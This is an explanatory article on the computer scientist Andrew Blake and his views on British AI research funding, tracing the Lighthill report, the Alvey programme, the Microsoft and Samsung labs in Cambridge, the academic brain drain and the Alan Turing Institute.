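# Andrew Blake on UK AI strategy, industry research labs and responsible AI

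## Blake's career and the British AI funding he grew up with

Andrew Blake (born 1956) is a British computer scientist who works on computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with getting machines to interpret images. He directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge and was the founding head of the Alan Turing Institute, which Britain created in 2015 as its national centre for data science. He then set up an AI laboratory for Samsung. He has also spoken publicly about where AI research should happen and who should pay for it.

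By his own account, Blake got into research by accident. After studying electronics at MIT, he took a job in Edinburgh with Ferranti, an electronics company, on a project to measure a helicopter's speed with a camera pointed at the ground. Ferranti cancelled the project, and Blake decided a university would suit him better than "some boss running out of money in the middle of the project". In 1980 he joined Donald Michie, a wartime Bletchley Park codebreaker who had started AI research at the University of Edinburgh in 1963. He finished his PhD in 1983, took a lectureship in Edinburgh's computer science department and left for Oxford in 1987. Microsoft hired him in 1999, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Andrew Blake*, an alumni profile, and he shared a Royal Academy of Engineering award in 2011 for the body tracking in Microsoft's Kinect games camera. According to Clare Hall's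 *Andrew Blake*, a profile by his Cambridge college, he directed the Microsoft laboratory from 2010 to 2015 and the Turing Institute from 2015 to 2018, headed the new Samsung laboratory from 2018 to 2022, and has been a consultant since.

Blake's views on research policy carry weight because he has dealt with research funding in several roles. He has relied on grants, run company-funded laboratories, led an institute that the state helped to found, and sat on the board of a public research funder from 2012. He is not a historian, however, and most of what follows comes from one oral history interview, Galanos and Blake (2024), which he gave on 24 April 2024 to Vassilis Galanos, a researcher on the history of AI. Blake was recalling events from some forty years earlier, and he admitted that parts of his memory were hazy.

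Under *broad funding*, a public body picks good researchers and lets them choose their own topics. Under *strategic funding*, the government or the funding body chooses the topics and then looks for people to work on them. The main public funder of British research today is UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which includes the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). In the 1970s, the relevant body for AI was the Science Research Council (SRC), which later became the Science and Engineering Research Council and was a predecessor of EPSRC.

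The argument over the two kinds of funding is older than any of these bodies except the SRC. Keliher's thesis on the Alvey programme, *Policy making information technology decisional analysis*, traces it to two principles. The Haldane principle held that scientists should get money without conditions. The Rothschild principle, which Lord Rothschild set out in 1971, held that applied research must have a customer, normally a government department, because scientists are not the best judges of what the nation needs. Keliher thinks the Haldane principle was always something of a myth, since the Ministry of Defence and others had long bought research as customers. Still, the Rothschild principle was new and in favour when the SRC began to worry about AI.

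### The Lighthill report

Blake said that the SRC brought in a very senior mathematician, Sir James Lighthill, to "do a hatchet job on AI". He put this down to a feud among the founders of AI at Edinburgh: Michie, the psychologist Richard Gregory and the chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had turned to the study of the mind. Blake had also heard that Longuet-Higgins complained to the SRC about Michie's use of publicly funded computers for private work, but he said this story could be wrong.

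The feud itself is well documented. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, describes deep disagreement among the founders about the nature and aims of AI, and says that the SRC called in Lighthill once it heard of the discord. Jim Howe led the Edinburgh AI department for almost twenty years and knew the people involved, but he mentions no misuse of computers. Lighthill (1972) gives a more bureaucratic reason in the report itself, *Artificial Intelligence*: the SRC was receiving more and more applications for AI research and wanted an outsider's view of the whole field.

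Lighthill, who held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge, called his survey a "highly personal view" formed over two months of reading and talking. He sorted AI into three categories:

- **Category A, advanced automation**, covered machines that replace people at particular jobs, such as reading printed characters, recognising speech or assembling products.
- **Category C, computer-based study of the central nervous system**, covered computer models of how brains and minds work, which scientists could test against data from biology and psychology.
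- **Category B, the "bridge"**, covered the building of robots that imitate human abilities (coordinating eye and hand, analysing a visual scene, using language) without doing any useful job. Researchers justified it by what it might feed into the other two.

Lighthill's argument rested mostly on this classification. He allowed that automation and brain modelling had some respectable achievements, though fewer than people had hoped for. But automation had closer ties to computer science, and brain modelling to neurobiology, than the two had to each other. If the bridge between them failed, there was no single field called AI for the SRC to fund, and Lighthill judged progress on the bridge to be the most disappointing of all. He wrote that no discovery in any part of the subject had yet had "the major impact that was then promised".

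The bridge category included Michie's robots and much of the vision research that Blake would later take up. Supporters of AI rejected the scheme outright. John McCarthy, one of the field's American founders, replied that most AI researchers would lose intellectual contact with Lighthill as soon as they took the three categories seriously. The scheme may have originated with Michie. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) found a very similar drawing, with two large areas and a bridge between them, in a report that Michie had delivered to the SRC in the 1960s, and concluded that Lighthill must have borrowed it directly or indirectly.

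Blake's description of the report as a hatchet job is partly right. Agar, a historian who worked through Lighthill's papers, showed that the SRC gave this supposedly independent reviewer a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), a retelling of the affair, leaves open how much the steer influenced him. Agar also found that Lighthill had held throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so robots that stacked toy bricks were never likely to impress him. The SRC seems to have picked a man who already believed roughly what it wanted to hear, which is subtler and probably more common than commissioning a hatchet job.

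### The winter, and who left

The British *AI winter*, a period in which funding for AI research and confidence in it collapsed, followed the report. Lighthill finished the report in July 1972 and the SRC published it in 1973. Howe dates the loss of confidence from then and says it lasted a decade. Blake's dates are looser. He put the peak of Edinburgh AI at about 1975 and the report after that, and spoke of the winter coming "in the late 70s".

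Blake's version is understandable, since "the late 70s" is a fair date for the low point of the AI winter, though not for its start. Edinburgh's most famous robot, Freddy II, which could assemble a wooden toy from a heap of parts, ran from 1973 to 1976, and its builders published their main paper in 1975. The best-known work of the era therefore came out after the report that supposedly ended it. The damage took longer to show. In 1974 the university reorganised AI into a single department and moved Michie into a small separate unit, and Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. By 1979 the department had four academic staff, according to *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024).

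Public money did not stop altogether either. In July 1979 a minister told the Commons that the SRC regularly assessed its support for AI and had just begun reviewing work relevant to robotics (Hansard, 1979). Blake recalled that the SRC gave Michie some grants even when he was in disgrace, and that Michie raised more from industry. As a student, Blake worked for Michie's consultancy, using an early machine-learning program to analyse data from BP's oil rigs.

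Blake said that in these years "talent fled all around the Earth", though he qualified this by saying it happened "to some extent". He could name at least one clear case of a researcher leaving Britain. Harry Barrow, who had helped to build Freddy, went to the Fairchild laboratories in America and did well-known work on vision there. But several of the other prominent researchers who left their posts stayed in Britain. Gregory went to Bristol in 1970, before Lighthill wrote his report, and Longuet-Higgins went to Sussex. Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, two more of Edinburgh's leading figures, moved to computer science at the same university in 1979. Galanos, who was interviewing many of the surviving researchers, told Blake that he had not found an authoritative account of people leaving after the report. Some researchers did go abroad, but nobody seems to have counted them.

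### Swinnerton-Dyer, Japan and the Alvey programme

Blake saw the revival firsthand. He recalled that in 1981 or 1982 Sir Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, an eminent mathematician like Lighthill, toured the country's computer science departments, and Michie's group sat in a circle and told him about their work. Blake called him the "antidote" to Lighthill and said he delivered "the verdict that he had been commissioned to deliver", that AI was important after all.

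The visits did lead to a report. In October 1982 Swinnerton-Dyer and Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, submitted *Artificial Intelligence research in the UK*, which Agar traced among Lighthill's papers. They called for a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Lighthill had consulted both men for his survey, and in 1973 Needham, whom Blake left out of the story, had published a comment saying that he basically agreed with Lighthill's conclusions. That earlier agreement makes Blake's suspicion that politics came before the verdict more plausible, but Blake gave no evidence that anyone told the two men what to find, and Needham may just have changed his mind in nine years.

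Lighthill did not change his view. In November 1982 he wrote that the reorganisation after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". That is hard to reconcile with a department of four, although the lean years did produce at least one piece of work of international importance, David Warren's Edinburgh version of Prolog, a programming language built on formal logic. It strongly influenced the Japanese government programme that then frightened the British government into action.

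Blake called that programme the "fourth generation" of computing, but it was the Fifth Generation, a term that a British minister credited to Japan (Hansard, 1982). He was right that the Japanese wanted machines that would do logic natively, and that their ambition was the spur. His sequence needs some adjustment, because he treated Swinnerton-Dyer's tour as the turning point that led to the new money. The minister was speaking in July 1982, three months before Swinnerton-Dyer and Needham reported, and he had already appointed a committee of industrialists and academics to advise on what support the new technology needed. The computer industry had asked for this committee, which was later named after John Alvey, an executive at British Telecom. AI was rehabilitated as a science at the same time as the industry was rescued, and most of the money came through the industrial rescue.

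Patrick Jenkin, the industry secretary, announced the Alvey programme on 28 April 1983, the year Blake finished his PhD. According to Hansard (1983), the programme would cost about £350 million over five years and fund research on software engineering, advanced chips, the interface between people and machines, and "intelligent knowledge-based systems". Universities would do some £50 million of the work, paid for entirely by the government. Companies would do the other £300 million and pay half, so the government would pay about £200 million in total. The Alvey committee had wanted the state to cover 90 per cent of some industrial projects, but Jenkin refused because he thought companies with so little at stake would let the research drift away from the market. He also hoped the programme would keep trained people working for Britain instead of its competitors, so the government, like Blake,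 was concerned about the brain drain. By June 1984 officials had given technical approval to 47 projects (Hansard, 1984).

Edinburgh benefited greatly. Howe says that his department grew from 4 academic staff to 15, and Blake credits Alvey money with building up the university's strength in language research. This was strategic funding, with ministers and industrialists choosing the topics, and its success is somewhat at odds with the case for mostly broad funding that Blake made in the same interview. The government's judgement about which fields mattered helped to end the winter, although the SRC's judgement on a whole field had helped to bring it on.

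Blake called the timing "fantastic" for him, but he did not say that Alvey paid for his research. He had a Royal Society fellowship, which freed him from teaching, and a grant that paid for computers and a research assistant, Andrew Zisserman, who became one of Britain's best-known computer scientists. His difficulty was at his own university, where he had taken a post in computer science. When the university created a new lectureship in computer vision, it gave the position to the AI department. Blake concluded that he could not build a group there, and in 1987, while Alvey was still running, he and Zisserman left for Oxford.

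Nationally, the results were mixed. In *To every thing there is a season*, Georghiou (2018) looked back on the official evaluation that he and colleagues had carried out during the programme. They found that Alvey had largely met its technical aims and had built a large research community. But too few British companies were able or willing to use its results, and leading participants such as GEC and Plessey kept losing ground. One project stalled because its contract required British hardware, which was reportedly far inferior to the available alternative. Georghiou thinks the disappointment contributed to a second AI winter, quieter than the first. Blake did not mention this in 2024, so his account of collapse and rescue makes the outcome sound better than it was.

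Blake recalled that the stigma outlasted his move to Microsoft, where he and his colleagues still avoided the term: "We didn't think it was safe to talk about AI until about 2010". He used to say that he did computer vision, because it "sounded more sensible". There is good evidence of this caution in the 1980s. According to Georghiou, the academics who shaped Alvey's AI work coined "intelligent knowledge-based systems" to escape the stigma left by Lighthill, and Jenkin's opening statement to the Commons did not contain the words "artificial intelligence" at all. For the next two decades, Blake's testimony is more or less the only evidence, and the caution was never universal. Edinburgh had a Department of Artificial Intelligence until 1998, and Blake guessed that its members had been more willing to use the term than he was.

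## Two company labs in Cambridge and the loss of academics to industry

Blake left Oxford for Microsoft in 1999 because he thought computer vision had begun to work. When he was a student, a computer needed an hour or more to process a single image, and nobody expected to sell anything. He recalled in the Galanos and Blake interview that around the turn of the millennium he decided "we can really do this now" and that the technology could be commercial. He did not mention pay. He was already well established at Oxford. According to *Q&A with Andrew Blake* (2013), a Microsoft biography, he had been a professor there since 1996 and held a senior research fellowship from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, in 1998–9.

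People use *brain drain* to mean either researchers leaving universities for companies or researchers leaving Britain for other countries. Blake's move from Oxford to a company lab in Cambridge was only the first kind. Both labs he ran look rather better if the worry is about Britain losing researchers than if it is about universities losing them.

### Microsoft Research Cambridge

Microsoft founded its Cambridge laboratory, its first outside the United States, in 1997 and committed £50 million to it over five years. It was an *industry research lab*, a company-owned laboratory whose scientists do research, which they often publish, and also work on products. Its first director was Roger Needham, who had written the 1982 report on AI with Swinnerton-Dyer and was by then a pro-vice-chancellor of Cambridge University.

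Needham explained the company's thinking to the journalist Tony Durham in *View from the Fens Windows* (1998). He said a small firm can pick up its technical agenda from its surroundings, but a big one has to create its own through research. Microsoft told him to hire the best people he could find and have them do what they were good at. "If every project you start succeeds, you have failed," one executive added.

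Needham took this literally and chose research subjects according to whom he could hire. Programming language theory was not on his agenda until Luca Cardelli, an Italian expert in it, joined and attracted two more specialists. Microsoft's headquarters already had a group working on neural networks, and told Needham to enter the field only if he could get one of two particular people. He got one of them, Chris Bishop of Aston University, who later ran the lab. Needham's approach, paid for by Microsoft's shareholders, was very close to the broad funding that Blake later urged on public funders.

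The best people were often in universities. One of Needham's deputies had been a professor at Glasgow. Tony Hoare, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, joined in October 1999 after retiring from Oxford. By January 2000 the lab had 48 researchers, many of them former academics, according to *Oxbridge brains reunion at MSR* (Durham, 2000). Blake also recruited from universities. He hired Andrew Fitzgibbon, another vision researcher, to Microsoft from Oxford, where Fitzgibbon had moved after a PhD at Edinburgh. When Blake told this story in 2024, he presented it as a successful career and did not mention the loss to Oxford.

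When Microsoft announced the lab, some people muttered that Cambridge had sold out to American money, according to The Irish Times' *Cambridge man can also talk business*. But Durham saw it as a small victory over the brain drain to the United States, which had already taken 10,000 Cambridge alumni. He had a point, because the lab brought together nine European nationalities and gave people who wanted a company's resources another reason not to move to the United States. However, several of the lab's hires were also losses to British universities.

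How much the universities lost depends partly on whether the people who left went on teaching. In 1997 Needham expected his recruits to teach at Cambridge and mentor its PhD students, Times Higher Education reported. But Matthew Stibbe, who visited the lab for a guest post on Microsoft's website, counted freedom from teaching and grant applications among its attractions, along with the freedom to publish. Microsoft researchers did teach and supervise at the university, but because teaching was optional for them, a department could not plan its courses around them.

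Blake became director in 2010. That year, Digital Health's *Stay sharp* (2010) put the lab's staff at more than 150, plus hundreds of summer interns. Needham had wanted to stop at about 50 because he thought a bigger lab would need layers of management. In an essay for his Cambridge college, *In the next few years we will see how far portable intelligence*, Blake wrote that he set out to build the best environment he could for research at the frontiers of computing. He moved the lab to purpose-built premises and concentrated on cloud computing and machine learning. He also recorded a welcome talk on Microsoft's laboratories. Microsoft Research summarises their mission there as advancing the state of the art, getting new technology into products quickly, and making sure the products have a future. Two of those three aims concern products, which fits Blake's reason for joining.

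### The Samsung AI Centre

Samsung opened its Cambridge lab on 22 May 2018 with Blake as its head. The Korean company wanted AI in all its smart devices by 2020, and bit-tech reported that it planned to have 1,000 AI researchers worldwide by then. Samsung (2018) presented the lab as a place for fundamental research and closer cooperation with British academics. In the college essay, Blake says more bluntly that Samsung needed more AI to stay ahead in consumer appliances, above all phones and televisions. At the launch he spoke about understanding human behaviour, including recognising emotions.

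Samsung said it aimed to increase its British research and development staff from 250 to 400 "in the near future". Bloomberg News' *Samsung to open AI research centre in Cambridge, England* (2018) put the new lab's staff at up to 150 AI experts, which was a possible maximum rather than the number who came. That figure equals the planned increase for the whole country, though Samsung's announcement described the 400 as research staff "including AI experts". BBC News' *Samsung AI centre to be based at Cambridge* described the company as "quite vague" about its plans. Theresa May, the prime minister, nonetheless welcomed the lab as a vote of confidence in British AI.

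Samsung said it was recruiting aggressively worldwide. A distinguished academic told the BBC that anyone with postgraduate research in machine learning could "name their price", and suspected that Samsung was already struggling to find people. Google's DeepMind had more than 700 staff in London by then. The BBC also asked whether the government had promised Samsung that it could still bring in foreign researchers after Brexit, and got no clear answer.

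Blake said Samsung chose Cambridge despite the fierce competition because the city's extraordinary reputation for science-based innovation made the best scientists and engineers want to work there. Samsung also pointed to the university's work on machine learning and to the other AI labs nearby, including Microsoft's, so Blake's old lab had helped to attract his new one. This is good evidence that company labs build up a local concentration of talent, although a newcomer also has to compete for the same people.

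Drawing on his experience at Samsung, Blake wrote that major advances mostly come from "extensive networks of talented scientists and engineers" across a company and around the world, although universities, and sometimes industrial labs, tend to credit individuals. His example was the camera software in the Galaxy S21 phones, to which all five of Samsung's new AI centres had contributed. He called it an incredible feeling to have added to technology that reached over a billion pockets and handbags every year, which no university department can offer. But this is one example from a man describing his own employer, and it concerns product engineering, where large teams are to be expected. Such a network also gives Britain jobs and expertise but little say over the results.

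### Who is left to teach

Six months before the Samsung launch, the *Guardian* published a confidential survey of leading research universities, including Oxford, Cambridge, Edinburgh, Imperial College London and University College London. Sample (2017) reported in *Big tech firms' AI hiring frenzy leads to brain drain at UK universities* that scores of scientists had left or turned down university posts for salaries two to five times higher. Some of the best younger researchers took jobs paying £80,000 to £200,000. The companies also attracted researchers with data and computing power that universities could not match. Good students were applying in large numbers while the staff who would have taught them were leaving or going part-time.

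"We are losing the next generation of academics," said Maja Pantic, a professor at Imperial who works on the computing of human behaviour. She also worried that so much expertise was ending up in a handful of companies instead of being spread through society. At a seminar that Research Professional News covered, she asked who would train the PhD and master's students if all the academics left. David Hogg, a professor of AI at Leeds, told the same seminar that he found it difficult to advise postdocs with top offers to stay in academia.

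Companies also have reason to worry about the loss of academics to industry. Needham said in 2000 that the most important thing to come out of university research was the people, meaning PhD students and experienced postdocs. If so, a firm that hires away most of a department reduces its own future supply of researchers. But the firm gets the whole benefit of each hire, while the resulting shortage is spread across all employers, so one company's restraint does little good unless the others also hold back.

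The survey is limited because it relied on universities' accounts of their own recruiting difficulties, and "scores" is only a rough figure. Sample cites a jobs website that put the average salary for a machine-learning engineer at £54,366, so the very high offers went to relatively few people. Some academics expected the demand to settle down, as it had after the dotcom boom.

Bishop, by then director of the Microsoft lab, defended the company's record in the same article. He said that researchers had long moved in both directions between Microsoft and the universities, and that luring students away too early risked "undermining the long-term health of our industry". Microsoft would not say how many AI researchers it had recently recruited, so his claim about movement in both directions is hard to check. In autumn 2018 the University of Cambridge announced a joint scheme with Microsoft to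 tackle the brain drain. Microsoft would give financial support to PhD students, postdocs and visiting researchers, and staff from each side would teach for the other.

Defenders of local labs can also point to the people who left Britain. ITPro's *Britain's tech talent is facing an AI brain drain* reported a *Telegraph* survey of 150 people who had taken postgraduate degrees or held research posts at five British universities. Only one in seven had joined a British technology start-up. Of the leading specialists who had left Britain, about a third were working for Silicon Valley companies and more than a tenth had gone to North American universities. A well-paid job in Cambridge might have kept some of them in the country, but their university departments would still have lost them.

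Sample lists Andrew Zisserman, Blake's former research assistant, among the prominent researchers who had moved to industry, because he had taken a post at DeepMind. Blake, by contrast, cited Zisserman's half-time work for DeepMind in 2024 as one of the marks of Zisserman's success, alongside a Royal Society research professorship. Zisserman was still at Oxford and still supervising his students, but for only part of his working week.

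### Blake's case for joint posts

At the Samsung launch, Blake talked about the research and left Samsung to address the question of poaching. The company said he would keep his affiliation with Cambridge University and continue to supervise PhD students. According to his website, *Professor Andrew Blake AI Consultant*, the affiliation was an honorary chair he had held since 2007, and he wrote in the college essay that he was not on the university's payroll. Cambridge got a distinguished supervisor at little cost, but he was hardly a replacement for a full-time professor.

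A year later he addressed the problem directly, in what seems to be his only public statement on it. He had chaired a Royal Society working group on data science, and in the Society's *Growing demand for data science leaves Britain vulnerable to skills shortages* (2019) he said that the tech giants' intense hiring drives were leading to "an exodus of researchers" from universities. The researchers wanted better data, more computing power and higher salaries. He proposed more joint posts between universities and industry, so that talented scientists would stay in academia and train their successors.

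Blake was running Samsung's lab when he said this, and the announcement introduced him only as chair of the working group. He did not say whether he counted Samsung or Microsoft among the culprits. The remark was still unusually frank for a man in his position, and because of it his career cannot be taken as a sign that he thought the drain harmless.

The working group's report, the Royal Society's *Dynamics of data science skills* (2019), argued that universities had lost one of their traditional advantages because big technology companies now let their researchers publish. Leaving academia was also something of a "one-way door", because university hiring committees look for publications and much company work produces none. One Cambridge lecturer told the group that his six years in Silicon Valley had been "completely wasted" on the academic career ladder, although he suspected they were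 part of why Cambridge hired him.

Blake's group therefore recommended "braided careers", in which a person holds jobs in two sectors at once. The American statistician John Tukey had worked this way at Bell Labs and Princeton. UKRI and other funders could pay for joint posts, and universities could give credit for work other than papers. The group also wanted better public computing facilities, since a joint post does not by itself give a university researcher a company's computing power.

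The report had much better figures on demand for data specialists than on academics leaving for industry. British employers advertised 8,157 jobs for advanced data specialists in 2013 and 27,033 in the year to June 2018, but the number of adverts also rises when people change jobs more often. The report cited two newspaper articles, one from the *Guardian* and one from the *Telegraph*, for the claim that the flow from universities might be unsustainable. Nobody had counted how many academics left, how many came back, or how much teaching universities lost as a result.

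Joint posts are a sensible compromise, but they give the university only part of a researcher's time. Sample's respondents wanted universities to allow more part-time positions, even though the drift of staff into part-time roles was one of the things hurting departments. A joint post helps the university if the researcher would otherwise have left completely, but hurts it if they would have stayed full-time. The working group had no data on which case is more common.

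### Pay and fellowships in 2026

The sums have since grown much larger. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on building AI in 2025 and were heading for $650 billion in 2026, according to *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, a March 2026 essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years.

The essay also cites a 2025 study that modelled careers using data from nearly seven million papers. It estimated that a very highly cited researcher about five years into a career was 100 times as likely to leave for a company in the next year as a colleague with ten years' experience and an average citation record. Because the two researchers differ in both experience and citations, the comparison exaggerates the effect of either youth or talent alone. It also doesn't show what share of any department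 left. It does support Pantic's fear that the next generation was the one at risk.

Schneier and Sanders share Blake's premise that important science is the work of teams. Blake used it to explain how a global company makes advances, while they conclude that paying fortunes for individuals is a mistake. They say universities should refuse to join in, raise the pay of students and postdocs, and compete on intellectual freedom and public purpose. They note that company research jobs that allow publication can attract people at salaries about 20 per cent lower than those that forbid it. So researchers will give up pay for freedom, though perhaps not when the gap is two to five times a university salary, and a company that allows publication can offer both high pay and freedom.

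They also value universities for independent criticism and ethical scrutiny of AI. Joint posts could weaken that independence, because a professor who draws half a salary from a technology company may be reluctant to criticise it. Blake argued for joint posts in 2019 as a way to keep teachers, and he did not discuss this risk.

Meta's reported offer to one person would pay for several 20-person cohorts of the government's Turing AI Fellows. The fellowships began with a promise in the 2018 budget of up to £50 million over four years to bring the world's best AI researchers to Britain. On 16 November 2026 UKRI announced 20 more fellows, with over £39 million in funding, or nearly £2 million each on average.

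Only three of the 20 hold Global fellowships, which are meant to attract AI researchers to Britain. The other 17 hold Pioneer fellowships, which help experts in other disciplines use AI. One project will improve the measurement of neutrinos, and another will study more than a million handwritten wills. These projects could spread AI expertise beyond computer science, which would partly address Pantic's complaint that a few companies hold most of it. But neither scheme's stated aim is to create the joint posts with industry that Blake's working group had asked UKRI to consider.

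## The Alan Turing Institute and how government should fund research

Blake ran the Alan Turing Institute, a public institution, between leaving Microsoft in 2015 and joining Samsung in 2018. Ministers had chosen its subject and provided more than half of its initial funding, and years after he left they demanded that it change direction. Its history is therefore a useful check on his 2024 advice about public funding.

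### How the institute began

The idea for the Alan Turing Institute came from the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister on science. In June 2013 its co-chairs, Mark Walport and Nancy Rothwell, sent David Cameron a letter, *The Age of Algorithms* (2013), with six recommendations. Five were about skills, from training schoolteachers in computer science to new master's courses. The last was for a national centre for research on algorithms and data science, named after Alan Turing.

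The council wanted this centre to do research, bring university and company researchers together, advise policymakers on the effects of algorithms, train senior people from business and the public services, and attract world leaders to Britain. The four outside experts whom the council thanked included Chris Bishop, then Blake's colleague at Microsoft, and Nick Jennings, who chaired a review of the institute ten years later.

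The funding was strategic from the start. The letter pointed out that the government's industrial strategy had already made the "information economy" one of 11 priority sectors. In a speech the same year, the minister David Willetts included big data among "Eight Great Technologies" that deserved state support, according to New Electronics' *A different approach to Big Data*. Officials then drew up a plan and a budget bid, according to the government's *How expert advice inspired the national centre for data science* (2026).

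George Osborne, the chancellor, announced £42 million for the institute in his March 2014 budget. A year later five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick) signed a joint-venture agreement with EPSRC, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute gets down to work*. Each university put in £5 million, and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, gave £10 million for research. The total was £77 million over five years, or about £15 million a year. The universities supplied about a third of the money and had representatives on the board.

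Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher then at Sheffield, doubted that a single institute was the right design. At an open meeting about the plans in 2014, he heard a lot of talk about "critical mass". He didn't think the idea suited data science, which needs no giant shared machine like a particle collider. British machine learning had grown up over twenty years as a network of strong groups in different cities, and experts were scarce everywhere. He thought Britain needed more points of contact between those experts and the people who could use their advice, and he worried that a flagship institute might deprive the existing network of resources. He did say, when the five universities were named, that he would have picked the same ones.

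The institute announced Blake's appointment in July 2015, and he started in October. In a statement published by the University of Cambridge, he said he found the vision "very compelling". Mathematicians and computer scientists from the country's top universities would work together to develop "the new discipline of data science" in an independent institute with strategic links to commerce and industry. Both the independence and the reliance on "top universities" later caused trouble, but the partners had agreed the structure seven months before he arrived.

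### Blake's argument for broad funding

Near the end of their April 2024 interview, Galanos asked Blake what advice he had for young AI researchers. Part of Blake's answer was about a row then in the news over who should succeed Ottoline Leyser, the Cambridge plant biologist who ran UKRI and had said she would step down in 2025. Sir John Bell, an Oxford immunologist and entrepreneur, suggested that a businessperson could replace her and bring more strategic thinking to UKRI's £8 billion annual budget, according to *UK scientists don’t need a corporate saviour as their boss*, a Financial Times column reposted by Today in the Markets.

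Sir Paul Nurse, a Nobel prize-winning biologist who led the Francis Crick Institute in London, represented the other side. He had said on a podcast that directing scientists was "like telling Picasso to paint in blue or red". Blake's verdict, in the Galanos and Blake interview, was that "Paul Nurse is right and John Bell is wrong". His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which research ideas will succeed.
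2. Neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units, are a good example. They turned out to be the winning technology in AI, but for decades most researchers, including Blake, sidelined Geoffrey Hinton, who had kept working on them.
3. A funder that picks topics will therefore miss some of the best ideas, while one that gives good people money and leaves them alone will end up paying for some of them.
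4. So the bulk of public research money should be broad, and strategic funding should be "quite selective".

The most sweeping version of this claim, that guessing the winners "never works", is Blake's paraphrase of Nurse. Blake said he still believed in Nurse's approach "to a great extent", which leaves some room for exceptions. He also thought broad funding helped bring up the next generation of researchers. The only reason he gave for having any strategic research was that "governments have to be appeased".

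Nurse's own position is a little milder than the paraphrase. In a February 2026 letter, written as president of the Royal Society, Nurse said that both mission-led and curiosity-driven research were needed, but that policymakers often underestimated curiosity-driven research.

### How much the Hinton case proves

Blake's account of Hinton is credible because he was admitting his own mistake. He said a famous book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had convinced researchers that neural networks were a dead end. Its proofs covered only networks with an input and an output layer, and no longer applied once Hinton and others added a layer in between. Even so, Blake thought the work looked like a "crazy kind of obsession". Hinton reasoned by intuition, and mathematically minded colleagues found him hard to follow. Blake could name only two people who had been able to interpret Hinton, Chris Williams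 and David MacKay.

But one success does not show how often neglected ideas work. Hinton is well known because he turned out to be right. There must also be researchers who spent forty years on an unfashionable idea that never worked, but interviewees don't mention them. Judging the policy would require knowing how many there were and how much their research cost.

Blake could fairly reply that the success rate hardly matters if the successes are big enough. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 ideas each cost the same to fund, and that one will return 1,000 times its cost and the rest nothing. A funder that backs all of them gets back ten times its money. A funder that backs ten at random gets the same return on average but has a 90% chance of missing the winner, which favours broad funding. But if the second funder has enough expertise to give it an even chance of including the winner in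 its ten, its average return is fifty times its money, five times the return from funding everything. Blake's conclusion therefore depends on experts being little better than chance at spotting good ideas, and the Hinton case is a single example of experts getting it wrong.

Hinton's example also does not clearly support broad funding in particular. Somebody has to decide who the "good people" are, usually a panel of other researchers, and other researchers sidelined Hinton. If hardly anyone could follow his ideas, an ordinary grant panel might well have turned him down too. Blake did not say who had paid for Hinton's work during those decades, and without knowing that, it is hard to credit any funding system with the result. Broad funding does offer many separate judgements, so one mistake does less damage. The Lighthill report showed what can happen when a funder relies on one man's opinion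 of a whole field.

Blake's own career includes two counterexamples. By his account, strategic money from the Alvey programme produced a new generation of language researchers at Edinburgh. The other example is the institute he led. He did not mention it in the interview, so he may have regarded it as one of the carefully selected exceptions. It was also less top-down than its origins suggest. Ministers chose the field, but the institute opened with workshops at which scientists would help to shape the research agenda, and it invited expressions of interest from prospective fellows. Much public research works like this, with politicians choosing the subject and researchers choosing the projects. Blake's rule does not help much in deciding how wide the subject should be.

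### Where UKRI's money goes now

Neither side clearly won the dispute over who should run UKRI. According to Research Professional News, Nurse had argued since 2015 that a highly distinguished scientist should lead the national funder. In February 2025 the government named Ian Chapman, according to Times Higher Education's *Nuclear fusion scientist Ian Chapman to be UKRI chief executive* (2025). Chapman is a scientist, but he had been running the UK Atomic Energy Authority, a large public body with a definite technological goal.

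UKRI has since begun dividing its budget by purpose, so Britain's research spending can be compared with Blake's advice. *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*, published in December 2025, covers £38.6 billion over the four years from 2026. The Campaign for Science and Engineering, a lobby group for research, gives £14.5 billion for curiosity-driven research and £8.3 billion for strategic government and societal priorities. According to UKRI, about £7 billion more will help innovative companies grow. The rest will pay for things that all three need, such as skills and infrastructure.

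Curiosity-driven research thus gets about 38 per cent of the total, or roughly half of what UKRI has assigned to a particular purpose. That is the largest share, though hardly the "bulk", and it may be an overestimate. The Campaign for Science and Engineering objected in *‘High-level mapping’ and past comparisons* that UKRI had counted all of universities' block grants for research quality as curiosity-driven, although universities spend some of that money on other kinds of research.

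UK research funding is moving away from Blake's position. Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025) reported that funding for curiosity-driven research would stay broadly flat, while spending on AI research would rise to almost £400 million a year by 2030. AI researchers will benefit, but if Blake is right, the next advance as important as neural networks could come from a field that nobody has made a priority.

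### The institute after Blake

The institute's troubles became public in June 2023, five years after Blake left as director. Tony Blair, the former prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, published a report saying that the institute had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge" of AI. They wanted the government to wind it down and fund a national laboratory called Sentinel, which would test advanced AI and learn to control it. They argued that Britain depended far too much on Google DeepMind, which had produced the vast majority of the country's top AI papers in 2020.

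Sir Adrian Smith, then the institute's director, told Times Higher Education that these comments were "ill-informed". The comparison with DeepMind was hard on the institute, because DeepMind had been spending about £1 billion a year, more than sixty times the institute's founding budget. The 2013 letter had also asked for a centre that would connect and advise people as well as do research. Blair and Hague's answer was that the state should not fund such a body if it could not afford to make it globally relevant.

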